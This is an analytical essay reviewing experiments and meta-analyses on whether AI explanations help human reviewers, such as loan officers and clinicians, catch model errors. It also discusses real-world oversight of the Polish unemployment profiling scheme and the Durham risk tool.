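Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but replies that the final decision can differ in accuracy from the system's output because a person usually makes that decision. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with advice from an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. Overall, they were right in 53.9 per cent of cases, compared with 55.5 per cent for people without the advice. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters did worse with an AI that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort with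 the more accurate one.

These results undermine the claim that accuracy is sufficient, but they do not show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that attributions and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement in experiments. He infers that current methods fail to make people understand the system, and that the experiments therefore provide little evidence about what real understanding would achieve. This defence is hard to test, because one can always claim that an explanation that failed did not produce understanding. His most direct evidence comes from explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check, including the maze experiment that Fok and Weld rely on. That evidence supports making verification easier at least as much as it supports explainability.

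Buijsman's argument about correcting mistakes is more persuasive. An applicant may agree with every fact in her file and still dispute how the bank weighed them. To do that, she needs to know the bank's reasoning, which an accuracy figure does not provide. He also discusses arguments that do not depend on outcomes. Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to information that lets them speak up for themselves, and Lazar argues that those who exercise power through AI owe an explanation to the people subject to it.

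A technical explanation may be the wrong thing to demand. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, opposes technical explainability in dealings between businesses and consumers and calls for "justifiable AI" instead. It objects that organisations often cite explainability as their only basis for legal compliance. It also notes that lawyers work with facts, evidence and chains of argument, while researchers have offered them texts in which an AI has marked the most relevant fragments. Leonelli similarly argues that an attribution shows which inputs influenced a prediction, but not whether the prediction meets any standard the organisation could defend.

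Buijsman similarly argues that the final decision must be explainable, but the AI that assists with it need not be. He concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions despite the difficulties, one cannot argue against it on outcomes alone. He prefers to give the AI a role in which nobody has to agree or disagree with its verdict. For example, one system for suspected sepsis suggests which tests to run, and doctors base their diagnosis on the results. A health insurer lets its software pay claims that score highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance and can explain every rejection in their own words.

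A bank could organise lending in the same way, approving high scores automatically and letting officers judge the other applications without seeing the score. The applicant would then receive reasons from the person who made the decision. The officers would still know that the software had not approved these applications, which might prejudice them. They would also need much more than a few minutes for each one.

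## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch AI errors

A bank that shows its loan officers a model's scores needs to know whether explanations would help them spot the wrong ones. Researchers have tested this by giving some people an AI's answer with an explanation and others the same answer without one. The result depends on what the researchers measure, because people can make better decisions overall while catching fewer of the AI's errors.

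### More right decisions, fewer errors caught

Suppose the bank's model decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 of them wrong. An officer reviews every decision and upholds or reverses it. The bank tries this first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions the officer reverses (of 100) | 50 | 30 |
| Right decisions the officer reverses (of 900) | 90 | 27 |
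| Errors that remain | 140 | 97 |
| Final decisions that are right | 86% | 90.3% |

The 140 errors are the 50 that the officer missed and the 90 that the officer introduced. With explanations, the officer misses 70 and introduces 27, for a total of 97. The bank could truthfully report that explanations raised accuracy by more than four percentage points. But an applicant whose case the model gets wrong now has a 30 per cent chance of a correction, down from 50 per cent. Without an officer, the bank would have made 100 errors.

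Psychologists separate the two changes with signal detection theory. It assumes that every decision looks suspicious to the officer to some degree. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the officer reverses whatever looks more suspicious than some threshold. The distance between the two averages, written d′, measures how well the officer can tell wrong decisions from right ones. The threshold measures how willing the officer is to reverse anything. If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, then:

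d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong decisions that the officer reverses, F is the share of right decisions that the officer reverses, and z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. Without explanations, d′ is z(0.50) − z(0.10) = 0 + 1.28 = 1.28. With explanations, it is z(0.30) − z(0.03) = −0.52 + 1.88 = 1.36. The officer has become only slightly better at recognising errors, but the threshold for reversing a decision has moved from 1.28 to 1.88 standard deviations above the average right decision, so the officer must be much more suspicious before reversing one.

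Nearly all of the gain comes from this reluctance to reverse decisions. An officer with the old d′ of 1.28 who reversed only 3 per cent of right decisions would catch about 27 wrong ones, leaving about 100 errors. The bank could therefore have avoided 40 of the 43 errors without explanations, by telling the officer to reverse fewer decisions.

Explanations prevented 63 needless reversals but let 20 more of the model's errors through. If an uncaught error does more than about three times as much harm as a needless reversal, the bank was better off without the explanations.

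### What a gain in accuracy can hide

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call the rejection of correct outputs under-reliance. In the invented example, explanations reduced under-reliance from 90 cases to 27 but increased over-reliance from 50 to 70, and nobody could see this from the accuracy figures alone. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and found 22. They left out several others that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Only two of the 22 studies tested people with experience of the field or of AI, and the rest tested novices.

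Some experiments cannot detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that persuaded people to accept any advice would have produced perfect accuracy in such a test. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could affect people differently.

A gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret when the AI is much better than the people it helps. Bansal, Wu and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). In every study they tabulated, the AI alone would have done better than people using it. In one, people who guessed others' income bracket were right 65 per cent of the time alone and 73 per cent with the AI. The AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Anything that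 makes people agree more often with such an AI will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them recognise its mistakes.

### Readable models and large mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the kind of readable model that Cynthia Rudin recommends. In four experiments, 3,800 American crowd workers estimated the sale prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood.

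Everyone who had a model's help saw its predicted price, and some also saw the formula behind it, which added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The formula had either two inputs or eight, but the researchers built both versions so that their rounded predictions agreed on nearly every flat. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

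In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output, so in that sense they understood it better. But on ordinary flats, their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw an eight-input model without its formula, although following the model would have made both groups more accurate.

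The researchers then showed everyone two odd flats. The first had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula badly overpriced it because it adds the same amount for every bathroom. People who could read the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The second, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was a real flat with a known selling price. People who saw the formula gave estimates further from that price than those who saw only the prediction, and people with no model came closest. A second experiment with 750 participants used prices closer to the American median and gave similar results.

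Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the flat. In their third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and then revised their estimates with its help. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the model's large mistakes about as well as those who didn't.

The fourth experiment tested the suspicion more directly on 800 people. Half of them saw a red message saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, seeing the formula again made people correct the model less. Among those who saw the message, there was no significant difference between people who saw the formula and those who did not, and people corrected the model more overall.

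These remedies stopped the formula from doing harm but did not make it helpful. The evidence on large mistakes also comes from only a few flats and one kind of model, and participants received a fixed fee however well they guessed. A loan officer who has used a points table for years may be less distracted by it than a newcomer.

The readable model did help the researchers, who could see from its formula that it gave too much weight to bathrooms and so knew which flats it would get wrong. The bank's compliance staff could look for such flaws in the same way before any officer relied on the score.

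### Explanations as a reason to agree

People may accept an answer more readily just because it comes with reasons. To test this, Bansal and colleagues needed an AI that was about as good as its users, so that users would gain little by agreeing with everything. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, others did the same for book reviews, and the rest answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law questions. Participants who did better than the AI earned a bonus.

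Everyone with AI assistance saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighting of the words that had influenced the AI most. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding highlighting brought the figure to 88 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

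Bansal and colleagues found a different pattern when they separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of those errors were obvious to people, who may have learned to distrust the AI. Participants could learn this quickly because they saw after each answer whether they had been right, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out.

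The result is hard to attribute to poor explanations. For the reviews, one of the researchers also picked out convincing phrases by hand, but these worked no better than those the software chose. Still, on the beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw the hand-picked phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. For the law questions, a researcher wrote short arguments for both the right and wrong options because no software could then do it well, though language models now produce such arguments readily.

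The finding is less firm than the number of participants makes it look, because the AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews in each set and seven of the 20 law questions. A different selection of errors might have produced a different result, as the book reviews suggest.

Later experiments have tried other kinds of explanation and tasks closer to the bank's. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people online to approve or refuse eight loan requests. Each group had either no AI, an AI without explanations, or an AI with one of four kinds of explanation. Feature attributions did not improve accuracy over the other conditions, but counterfactuals did, even though participants found them harder to understand.

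This is one of the more encouraging results for counterfactuals, and it shows that people's feeling of understanding is a poor guide to which explanation helps them. But Cau and Spano trace the benefit to cases where the AI was right, in which counterfactuals led people to follow it more. That could be useful to a bank, but it isn't evidence that the bank's officers would catch more wrong refusals.

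*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined why explanations might lead people to follow wrong advice. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Of the participants, 102 saw a feature attribution based on Shapley values and 98 did not. The model advising them was right 98 per cent of the time on ordinary test data, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was right only half the time, no better than chance on a question with two possible answers.

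Matschak and colleagues counted how often participants changed their first answer to match the AI. Across both groups, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one an average of about once in the 12 tasks, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. Switching to match the AI therefore left the average participant with about 0.4 fewer right answers.

Afterwards, participants rated how well they could follow the AI's reasoning, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. In a statistical model of these ratings, people who found the AI more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible, and both opinions were associated with following it when it was wrong. Among people with similar opinions of its competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made this mistake less often. Transparency may therefore help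 people check the AI's output but also give them reasons not to check it.

The experiment by Matschak and colleagues suggests a plausible way that explanations could increase over-reliance, but it is weak evidence that they did. Explanations were assigned at random, but people's impressions of transparency were not, and someone who had gone along with the AI might well describe it as clear and competent afterwards. The simple correlation between receiving explanations and switching to a wrong answer was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people.

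### Clinicians and wrong advice

One might expect professionals to resist wrong AI advice better than crowd workers, who have little expertise to check it against. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each chose antidepressants for 17 invented patients, five without advice and 12 with recommendations that supposedly came from AI models. One in three of these recommendations was wrong.

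Five experienced specialists had rated the possible drugs for each patient, and a clinician's choice scored 1, 0.5 or 0 based on those ratings. The average score was 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it, although accepting every recommendation would have scored 0.667. Right advice did not significantly improve the score, while wrong advice lowered it to 0.299.

The recommendations came with different explanations, or with none. One kind listed four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation, and another gave prescribing rules written by specialists. A "placebo" explanation stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes.

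| Clinicians' information | Average score |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.357 |
| Wrong advice, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong advice, placebo | 0.311 |
| Wrong advice, patient features | 0.262 |
| Wrong advice, prescribing rules | 0.327 |

Specialists scored significantly lower when wrong advice came with an explanation listing patient features than when they had no advice. Wrong advice without an explanation accounted for more than half of that drop, and Jacobs and colleagues found no significant difference between scores with the patient features and scores with no explanation. Their results show that wrong advice can mislead specialists and that the explanations did not reliably protect them.

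The clinicians could not learn how reliable the AI was, because the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model. The score measures agreement with five experts, not whether patients got better. Even without advice, clinicians rarely agreed with the experts, so some may have rejected good recommendations because they disagreed about the treatment.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) used a more systematic kind of error. They randomly assigned 457 clinicians in 13 US states to receive AI predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw three predictions from an ordinary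 model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

Clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, but the difference between those two drops was not statistically significant.

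According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw the model using bone density to diagnose pneumonia had good reason to ignore it. Yet these faithful explanations did not restore clinicians' accuracy.

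Such explanations may still help. When the model was biased, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their effect ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Clinicians' average results, unlike those for the beer reviews, were better with explanations whether the model was sound or biased. This is consistent with clinicians becoming slightly better at telling good advice from bad, but the data could not establish that they did. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have made up for less than two thirds of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased model.

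*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result with ordinary predictions. In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with a prediction and finally with an image showing what had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the image, but the second gain was not significant. All the neurosurgeons followed the same order, so the last figure could also reflect a third look at the scan. The reviewers rated only eight studies, 15.7 per cent of those they assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

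### Pointing to what needs checking

Explanations help more when they save people work, as a path drawn through a maze does. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how much effort it took to solve a maze or check the AI's answer. They found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when checking took much less effort than solving. On this account, people who ignore an explanation may be making a reasonable choice about where to put their effort.

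The AI and its explanations were simulated, which gave the researchers close control over both. Cau and Spano add that the same experiments tested for differences between people who enjoy mental effort and people who avoid it, but found no evidence of any on the hard mazes. They suspect these mazes were so difficult that nearly everyone relied on the AI.

The red message about bedrooms and bathrooms is one way to apply the idea where no display can prove the answer. It directed people to the fact that made the model's prediction doubtful, which they could confirm at a glance, without giving any information about the model itself. A bank's software could similarly warn an officer that an applicant's recorded debt is unusually high for her income, before explaining how the model weighed that debt.

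Such a warning works only if someone has anticipated the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the odd flats themselves, and they suggest training a second model to find unusual cases. That model would miss some, and an officer who had come to expect warnings might pay less attention to files without one, though they did not test this.

The clinicians in Jabbour's study also saw the source of the problem, but it did not help them. One possible reason is that the red message stated the problem in words, while the clinicians had to work out from an image that bone density should not matter. Nobody has shown this by comparing words and images in the same task.

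### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach changes when people see the AI's answer. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures that interrupt quick judgements and make people think a problem through. A simple version withholds the AI's advice until the person has made a decision.

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing measures in 2021 with a simulated AI that helped people swap ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, counts cognitive forcing among the more promising ways to reduce over-reliance. But Cau and Spano report that people who enjoy mental effort trusted and liked the measures less than simple explanations, although these people generally performed better than the other participants. People who avoid mental effort found the task more demanding and the system more complex. An employer that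 chooses software by staff preference might therefore reject a design that makes staff more careful.

The third apartment experiment gives only indirect support for the same conclusion. The readable formula did no harm once people had made their own estimates, but everyone in that experiment estimated first. One can therefore judge the effect of estimating first only by comparing the results with those of the earlier experiments, which also differed in other ways.

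Participants in Matschak and colleagues' experiment gave a first answer for every car, but they still abandoned a correct one in about one in 12 tasks. The researchers still recommend recording an independent judgement before the AI's explanation appears. Their experiment had no group that skipped the first answer, so it cannot show whether answering first reduces mistakes.

Greater motivation may not solve the problem either. In an experiment that did not test explanations, Johnson had participants diagnose a fictional bone disease in computer-generated creatures. They judged 40 images alone and later saw the same images again with an AI's advice, which was wrong for 12 of them. Some participants believed the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus was at stake, while the others believed it was life-threatening and they could lose a £4.50 bonus by making too many mistakes.

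People under higher stakes took longer to decide with the AI but accepted more of its wrong advice. When the AI was wrong and participants had been right alone, the typical participant under high stakes kept the right diagnosis in only a third of cases, compared with 42 per cent under low stakes, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the changes in diagnosis may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, because pilot tests suggested that people did not realise they were seeing the same images twice.

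This result is tentative because the analysis included only 52 participants, but it fits the evidence on checking. Johnson suggests that people who cannot verify their own judgement may defer to the AI when under pressure. A bank that only reminds its officers how much a loan matters to the applicant may slow their decisions without improving them.

Because deciding first takes a loan officer more time, the bank could require it only for applications where the model's confidence is low. In both of Bansal and colleagues' sets of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors fell in the half where it was less confident. An officer who decided first on only that half could catch most of the mistakes with half the effort. On the eighth error, which the AI made with high confidence, the officer would see the AI's answer before forming an opinion.

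## The average effect of explanations across studies

Each experiment on flats, beer reviews or antidepressants covered one kind of task and only a few of the AI's errors. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. To put different tasks on one scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. Hedges' g is this ratio with a correction for small samples, and by convention an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

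### What explanations add to an AI's advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants did classification tasks, such as judging whether a borrower would repay, whether a mushroom was edible or whether a hotel review was fake. Haag accepted only studies that gave each person one kind of support, because people who work first without help and then with it may improve through practice. Haag also excluded experiments in which people predicted the model's output, so the results concern people's decisions, not their comprehension of the model.

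Haag compared explained AI advice with no support among 4,589 participants and found an effect of 0.52 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). This includes the benefit of seeing the AI's answer, which people would also get without an explanation. Haag isolated the effect of the explanations by comparing explained with unexplained AI advice among 7,706 participants, and found an effect of 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16).

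Suppose a bank's loan officers decide 80 per cent of cases correctly on average, with a typical spread of 10 percentage points between officers. An effect of 0.09 would raise that average by 0.9 points, which is nine more correct decisions in every 1,000. The interval runs from one to 16 more. If the officers' scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen officer with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen officer without them about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect.

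Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had reached a similar result in a smaller study, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found that explained AI advice improved people's performance, but no more than the AI's predictions alone did. Haag reports that they had only nine articles and that their estimate for explanations was similarly small. The larger pool made the estimate more precise but not much more encouraging.

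An average this close to zero could result from large gains in some studies and large losses in others. Sampling error explains only about half of the variation among Haag's results. Most of the rest came from five of the 68 estimates, and without them the average was still 0.10. Haag concludes that the effect depends heavily on the setting, but the calculation suggests a weaker conclusion, that explanations made little difference to accuracy in most of these experiments and a noticeable difference in a few.

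### Larger gains in weaker studies

Risk of bias is the danger that the way researchers design, run or report a study distorts its result. For example, if they exclude inattentive participants after assigning people to groups, they may remove more from one group than the other, so that the groups are no longer comparable. Haag rated the risk as low in 17 studies and high in four, and raised some concerns about 12. The most common problem was that researchers had not described how they assigned people to groups, or had not checked whether the groups were alike at the start.

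| Studies comparing explained with unexplained AI advice | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples from the data | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The apparent benefit of explanations was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, and the differences between the three risk groups were statistically significant. Haag also calls the effect in the middle group significant, although the published interval includes zero. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The sounder evidence is therefore compatible with no average benefit, and it makes an average gain of more than about 1.5 points in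 the bank example unlikely.

Even the low-risk studies may slightly overstate the benefit of explanations. Haag still counted a study as low-risk if its only fault was that the researchers had not published an analysis plan in advance, because few in the field do. Without a published plan, researchers can try several analyses and report the most favourable. However, a standard statistical test found no sign that journals had suppressed disappointing results.

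The lower half of the table gives little guidance to a bank choosing which kind of explanation to show its officers. Only feature attributions had a significant effect, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The interval for counterfactuals is wide enough to include a small benefit or a small harm, so it does not contradict Cau and Spano, whose loan experiment favoured them. Haag's counterfactual category is also broad, since it includes "anchors", which tell people which changes would leave the output the same. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) tested anchors and found that the AI's predictions tended to help people but the explanations added nothing.

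Haag suspects that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the kind of explanation. For instance, counterfactuals might suit someone exploring how a system behaves but slow down someone who has to classify cases quickly. This interpretation is reasonable, but the meta-analysis did not test it because it did not measure fit.

The accuracy figures also do not show the over-reliance found in earlier experiments. In two of the lending experiments that Haag summarises, some explanations led people to rely more on wrong predictions. In another, people given explanations were generally more accurate but also followed the model's biases more closely.

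### Better than the person, worse than the AI

A bank could also ask whether its officers and its model together do better than the model alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) calculated 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that had measured how well people alone, the AI alone and both together performed. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a loan officer does.

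People with an AI did better than people alone (an effect of 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (an effect of −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07). In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

The combination worked better when people were more accurate than the AI. In the same series of experiments, people classified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Across all the studies, combining people and AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two alone when people were more accurate, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a bank whose model is much more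 accurate than its officers should not expect their reviews to raise overall accuracy, though it may have other reasons to keep them.

Explanations did not change this result. The effect was −0.25 (interval −0.43 to −0.06) where people received explanations and −0.21 (interval −0.41 to −0.01) where they did not. Showing how confident the AI was made no significant difference either. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers pay less attention to explanations and confidence scores and more to how people and AI divide the work. But only three of their experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, which was too few to establish a benefit.

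This comparison is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's. Haag compared people who did the same task in the same study, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues compared all the results with explanations against all those without, and the two sets may differ in other ways. Both meta-analyses include the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, among others, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

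### Learning when to trust the AI

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that most experiments gave participants little chance to learn when an AI goes wrong, because participants never found out which answers were right. They checked the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis for outcome feedback, meaning that participants were told the correct answer after making a decision. Only ten of the papers included any. Participants typically attended a single session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases.

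Berger and colleagues then compared the joint performance of people and AI with that of the better of the two alone. The table gives their estimates of g with 95 per cent credible intervals. Each interval contains the true effect with 95 per cent probability if the statistical model is right.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |
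| Explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When people received explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both, the pair tended to do better, but the interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve joint performance only if feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. For example, a person who sees that the AI relied on an applicant's address, and then learns that its answer was wrong, can be more suspicious of the next decision based on an address.

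The conclusion is plausible, but the data do not fully support it. No study in the pool varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for the characteristics Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, such as the type of task, and the pattern remained. But the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 effect sizes, and just five papers offered both. With so few papers, it is hard to rule out that some other feature they shared explains the result.

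Another difficulty is that the 0.30 measures how much people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone, not how much the explanations contributed. Bansal and colleagues gave people feedback after every answer, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve performance. Explanations also added nothing in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, which Berger and colleagues list among the papers with feedback. In at least two of the five papers, then, feedback was not enough to make explanations useful.

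Better joint performance may not mean that people caught more of the AI's errors. Using data on individual trials from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a more accurate AI when they had informative signals about it. This raises accuracy, but people can do it simply by agreeing with the AI more often. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign both explanations and feedback, then count how many of the AI's errors people catch.

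### When the outcome never arrives

If feedback turns out to be necessary, many overseers will have trouble getting it. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from feedback that is late or unreliable, and the feedback a loan officer gets is usually both. If the officer upholds the refusal of the car loan, the bank never finds out whether the woman would have repaid it, and if the officer overturns the refusal, finding out may take years.

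The officer can therefore discover that an approval was a mistake, but not that a refusal was. Suppose the officer reviews 100 refusals and overturns ten, and two of those ten borrowers default. The officer remembers two bad approvals but cannot know how many of the other 90 applicants would have repaid in full. The officer could learn to leave refusals alone, even if the model refuses too many people.

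A single repaid loan does not prove much either. If the model's estimate of a 9 per cent default risk is correct, the woman still has a 91 per cent chance of repaying. To measure a 9 per cent default rate to within two percentage points, the officer would need the outcomes of nearly 800 similar loans. Few officers overturn that many refusals, but a bank's compliance staff could pool the results from many officers.

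Recruiters face the same problem because they do not see how rejected candidates would have performed. A doctor who sends a patient home may not hear of a later diagnosis at another hospital.

Officers get quick feedback on some mistakes. For example, an officer who calls to check a doubtful debt record learns at once whether it was wrong. A bank could also let officers practise on old applications with known outcomes, but nearly all of those would come from people who received a loan, so officers would learn least about the applicants the model refuses.

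### Experienced staff and rare errors

All 370 effect sizes that Berger and colleagues examined came from laboratory or online settings, and 332 of them came from single-session studies. They show how people behave when they first use an AI, whereas a loan officer may use the same model for years. Over that time, the officer might learn where the model fails, or might stop checking it because it is nearly always right. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and other participants, but an expert in a task can still be new to a particular AI.

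Short experiments are also badly suited to studying rare errors. If a model is wrong once in 100 cases, only about a quarter of participants who judge 30 cases will see any errors. Researchers avoid this by using a less accurate AI or by selecting cases that it gets wrong. Participants then see errors often, which may keep them more alert than staff who see one a month.

Suppose the bank's model makes ten errors in 1,000 decisions. Officers catch five of them without explanations and all ten with explanations, and they reverse no more correct decisions than before. The explanations double the number of errors caught but raise accuracy by only half a percentage point. With a spread of 10 points between officers, that is an effect of 0.05, which equals Haag's estimate for the studies with a low risk of bias and is not distinguishable from zero. An explanation that made officers miss all ten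 errors would lower accuracy by half a point, an effect that the interval around Haag's estimate barely excludes.

Vaccaro and colleagues note that a rare error can be extremely harmful in radiology or bail decisions. They think it is worth keeping people involved in such decisions if doing so prevents these errors, even where the AI is more accurate on average. They propose that researchers weight each kind of error by the harm it causes. Haag's average weights every wrong answer equally, whether someone misjudges a hotel review or a poisonous mushroom.

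## What human reviewers do with deployed systems

Unlike most participants in those experiments, officials and professionals who review software's output at work have a queue of cases waiting and a manager who can ask why they overrode the software. Studies of their work show obstacles that are missing from laboratory experiments, but these studies seldom establish which of the system's outputs were wrong.

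### Three profiles for the unemployed in Poland

From May 2014, Polish labour offices used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. An adviser interviewed each person at a computer and entered the answers. The software scored each of 24 items, such as age, education, disability and time out of work, from 0 to 8 points and used the points to assign a profile. The first profile was for people who needed little beyond job offers. People in the second were eligible for most of the offices' programmes, including training and subsidised jobs. The third was for people far from employment, who qualified for only a few kinds of help and often got none because their local office did not offer them.

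Advisers could change the profile, so officially the software only gave advice. Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz studied the scheme for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), they reported that advisers changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases. They found that advisers rarely made changes because they had little time to consider individual results, feared repercussions from their superiors and believed the computer was objective.

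Advisers saw the profile but not the reasons for it. The labour ministry withheld the scoring rules from the public, and Panoptykon went to court to obtain them. If a woman in the third profile seemed eager to work, her adviser could not tell whether her age, her months out of work or a mistyped answer had put her there. A list of her points would have shown the reason. But it would not have given the adviser more time, and acting on it carried a risk. An adviser who moved her to the second profile might have to defend the cost of her training, but would have nothing to defend if she stayed in the third.

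The scheme ended for a different reason. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, rather than a minister, had to specify which data the profiling could use, and the government abolished the scheme in 2019.

### How much an override rate can prove

An override rate of 0.58 per cent could mean that advisers approved the results without checking them, or that they checked carefully and the software was nearly always right. If advisers changed six of 1,000 profiles and only those six were wrong, the review worked perfectly. If 200 were wrong, advisers corrected at most 3 per cent of them. To find out which is closer to the truth, experienced advisers would have to assess a random sample of job-seekers without seeing the software's answer.

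The official count also misses disagreement that advisers did not record as an override. An adviser could have gone back and changed an answer to obtain a different profile.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes a similar pattern in the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017. The tool rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, and the EDPS considers this a classic case of automation bias. The EDPS may be right, but frequent agreement does not prove automation bias, because the officers might have reached the same conclusions without the tool.

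Officials' accounts of their own behaviour are also uncertain, because it is easier to blame the workload than to admit to not looking. Neither the Polish nor the Durham figures include a comparison group of similar officials who had explanations or more time, so they cannot be used to measure the effect of either. Researchers also tend to study systems that have already caused controversy, so review probably fails less often than the well-known cases suggest.

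### Call screeners and a faulty score

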